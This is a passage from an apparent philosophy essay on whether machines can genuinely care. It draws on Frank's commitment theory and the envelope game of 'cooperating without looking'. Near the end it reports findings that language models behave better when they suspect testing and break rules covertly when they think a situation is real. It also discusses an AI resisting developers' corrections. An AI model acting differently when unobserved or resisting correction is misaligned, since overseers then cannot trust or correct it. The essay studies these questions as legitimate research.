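A functionalist can try to answer the objection by arguing that caring itself has a function. The economist Robert Frank gave the best-known account of that function in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions help people by committing them to actions they would otherwise have good reason to avoid.

In one of his examples, Smith wants to steal Jones's briefcase, which is worth $200. Taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Smith knows that Jones is coolly rational, he can steal the briefcase safely. If he knows that Jones would be furious and go to court whatever it cost, he will leave the briefcase alone. Jones benefits from his temper because he will rarely have to act on it.

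Frank explained love and guilt similarly. Someone who stays only until a better partner is available is a poor choice, because they may leave if the other person falls ill or loses a job. Someone in love is a safer choice. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating can also be trusted with money they could steal without being caught. These emotions work this way only if other people can recognise them and they are hard to fake.

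This runs into the problem Binmore raised for Gauthier, since anyone who could show the signs of love without the commitment would do better still. Even if the love is sincere today, the lover might leave tomorrow. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) offers a model with a weaker assumption, that people can notice whether someone is calculating, even if they can't see each other's future choices.

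### Cooperating without looking

If you ask two colleagues to proofread a paper, one may agree at once while the other first asks how many pages it has. Even if both do it, you will probably trust the first more the next time you need help. Hoffman and colleagues explain this with what they call the envelope game. It has two players, here called the helper and the partner, and each round goes as follows.

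1. The helper receives a sealed envelope that contains the temptation to defect. It is low with probability p, which is more than a half, and otherwise high.
2. The helper decides whether to look inside.
3. The helper cooperates or defects.
4. The partner, who has seen whether the helper looked and what the helper did, continues the relationship or ends it. If the partner continues, there is another round with probability w.

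If the helper cooperates, the helper gets a and the partner gets b, both positive. If the helper defects, the partner gets a negative payoff, d, and the helper gets c_l when the temptation is low or c_h when it is high, where c_h > c_l > a. The model also assumes that pb + (1 − p)d is less than zero, so a partner would do better with no relationship than with a helper who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

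Suppose the partner leaves if the helper looks. A helper who never looks and always cooperates can expect a total of a/(1 − w). A helper who is going to look will lose the relationship anyway and might as well defect, which brings in the average temptation. Not looking is therefore an equilibrium if

a/(1 − w) ≥ pc_l + (1 − p)c_h

If the partner doesn't mind looking and leaves only after a defection, the helper can wait for a high temptation and take it. Cooperation is then an equilibrium only if the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation:

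a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h

Suppose a = b = 1, c_l = 2, c_h = 20 and d = −20. The temptation is low nine times in ten, and each round has an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. The relationship is then worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to the helper. The average temptation is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, which is less than 5, so a helper who doesn't look has no reason to defect. But a high temptation is worth 20, so a helper who looks will defect when the temptation is high. The table gives both players' expected totals, with the helper's first.

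| Helper's strategy | Partner leaves after a look or a defection | Partner leaves only after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Look, but cooperate anyway | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Look, and cooperate only if the temptation is low | 2.9, −1.1 | 10.4, −3.9 |
| Always defect | 3.8, −20 | 3.8, −20 |

If a partner tolerates looking, the helper can cooperate nine times out of ten and then take the 20. This more than doubles the helper's total and leaves the partner worse off than if they had never met. If the partner would leave at the first look, the helper does best not to look. With these payoffs, not looking is still best for helpers as long as at least 72 per cent of partners would leave over it.

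A look does no harm in itself, but Hoffman and colleagues show that if there is even a small chance that the helper will look, the partner does better by treating a look as a reason to leave. They also ran simulations in which successful strategies spread through a population, as they might through evolution or imitation. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking. Others settled on constant defection and partners who always left, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs are.

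Some experimental evidence supports the model. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet immediately than of someone who hesitated. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, found that participants were less likely to check what helping would cost them when they knew others were watching. This supports the claim that not calculating earns trust, though it also suggests that some people avoid calculating partly for show.

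The model gives a functionalist a reason to want more from a machine than the restraint of Gauthier's agent, which may know what it could gain by defecting and cooperate anyway. Partners who can't read its program have to worry that it will defect when the gain is large enough. A language model that reasons in writing may also show its partner that it is looking at what it could gain by defecting. That may be a further disadvantage of the reasoning models that cooperated less in public goods games.

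### Whether the model captures concern

Hoffman and colleagues think their model shows that authentic altruism is possible. In the model, people who think only about the benefits to others earn more trust, and that trust can be worth more than what they would gain by giving in to temptation. A critic may answer that this makes altruism a good business policy, like the shopkeeper's honesty.

As with the daughter whose parents taught her honesty because it pays, the reason a motive exists is not the motive itself. A mother's love for her child may exist because it helped her ancestors spread their genes, but it is the child she loves. The shopkeeper differs from the mother because he has the benefit in mind when he sets his prices, and he would change them if honesty stopped paying.

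A more serious limitation of the model is that it defines its helper by what the helper ignores, and many things ignore their own interests without caring about anybody. A vending machine, for example, never considers whether to keep the customer's money. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that much evolutionary game theory is neutral about whether players understand the game. A strategy of not looking could spread among creatures that did not know they had partners.

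Concern also involves paying attention to the other person. Hoffman and colleagues come close to this when they discuss politicians. Voters want a politician to think hard about how many people a war would kill, but not about how it would affect her chances of re-election. Considering the harm to others while ignoring the effects on oneself is a better description of concern than simply not looking. But it comes from their discussion of the model and isn't part of the model itself, in which the envelope contains only the helper's own temptation.

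An agent can also calculate too little. The same theory may explain why people refuse even to discuss trading a sacred value, such as life, against anything else. Hoffman and colleagues warn that policies based on such refusals can be bad for society, and give the ban on euthanasia as an example. The policy's advocates look trustworthy, while everyone else is harmed. An agent could therefore earn trust without helping anyone.

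The model therefore explains why we value concern and describes part of how a concerned agent behaves. An agent that also attends to other people's interests may still lack something, depending on what caring is.

### Caring as a disposition and as a feeling

Caring can mean a stable disposition to give weight to someone's interests, notice when they are at risk, and act to protect them. It can also mean a feeling, such as tenderness or worry. People usually have both, but they can have one without the other. A father who is fast asleep still cares about his daughter, though he isn't feeling anything about her. A man may weep over a film about refugees and never do anything to help them.

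In Kant's version of the objection, moral worth does not depend on feeling. He imagines a kind man whose troubles have destroyed his sympathy for others, but who still makes himself help them because it is his duty. Kant thinks this man's help has moral worth, while help given from natural warmth does not. A machine's lack of feeling would therefore not by itself deprive its actions of moral worth. But the machine would have to act on a principle because it recognised the principle as binding, and Kant thinks that requires a free and rational will.

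The argument Purves and his co-authors make may not require the feeling either. On common accounts, taking something as a reason means having something like a belief that it counts in favour of an act, or having it stand out when one thinks about what to do. They deny that a machine could have either attitude, but neither obviously requires an emotion. If a machine responded as Semler's robot does to the risk of hurting someone, they would have to explain why it still wasn't treating the harm as a reason.

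Sparrow holds that a moral agent must be able to feel remorse, and a machine that only corrected itself would not feel it. The comparison with psychopaths is ambiguous because psychopaths lack both the usual feelings and the usual restraint. The woman in hospital might accept a stable disposition in place of feeling. If her friend had felt numb that month but visited her because she needed company, she would have little to complain about.

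On Frank's account, feeling matters because people can't inspect each other's dispositions, so an emotion that is hard to fake serves as a guarantee. An artificial agent might offer a different guarantee, such as code that its partner can read. If emotion matters only because it makes commitments credible, such an agent doesn't need it. Critics like Véliz, who holds that moral agency requires sentience, will say that this replaces concern with something else. They may be right, but that wouldn't show that the agent must be untrustworthy.

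### Testing a machine's sincerity

Tests of behaviour can help distinguish a stable disposition to care from the shopkeeper's kind of conformity, though they cannot show whether a machine feels anything. The shopkeeper would presumably behave differently if nobody could find out, if cheating paid better than honesty, or if he could rid himself of any scruples that got in the way. Experimenters could put a machine in each of these situations.

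To find out how a machine behaves when unobserved, testers would have to convince it that nobody is watching. That has become difficult with language models. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and that they were less likely to break rules covertly when they thought so. Anthropic reported the same year that one of its models misbehaved more often when it had written that a situation seemed real. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

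These findings don't prove that the models were behaving strategically. But the models behaved worse when they thought the situation was real or had not identified it as a test, which would not be explained by their seeing no harm in playing along with fiction. People are not perfectly consistent either, since Jordan and colleagues' participants calculated less when others were watching. It would be unfair to require a machine to behave identically whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but a large difference would suggest that its restraint depends on being watched.

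Experimenters could adapt the envelope game to test whether a machine shows restraint even when it would gain by defecting. Before each choice, they could give the machine two sealed envelopes. One would state what it could gain by defecting, in something it needed for its task, and the other would state how defecting would affect its partner. A calculating agent would open the envelope about its own gain. An agent that only followed a rule would need neither. An agent that cared about its partner would open the partner's envelope and act on what it found. The experimenters could then reveal the machine's own gain and raise it from round to round. An agent that eventually defects may still care to some extent, as most people do, but one that defects as soon as it would gain by it shows no more care than the shopkeeper.

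The most revealing test would be to let the agent change its own disposition. Suppose a father could take a pill that would make him richer and happier but indifferent to his daughter. If he loves her, he will refuse it because he cares now about what would happen to her, even though he would have no regrets after taking it. Someone who had adopted a disposition only because it benefited them would drop it when it stopped doing so. Experimenters could offer a machine an edit that would remove its concern for its partners and improve its score, and see whether it accepted.

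A machine might refuse the edit because it protects all its settings, good or bad, so the experimenters should also offer edits that would make it more considerate. An agent that cared about its partners would have a reason to accept those. The experimenters should also test how it responds when its developers decide to change it. A machine that cared about people but might be mistaken about what was good for them would have a reason to let others correct it. If it resisted every correction, citing its concern for people, its disposition would be stable, but those people would have good reason to worry.
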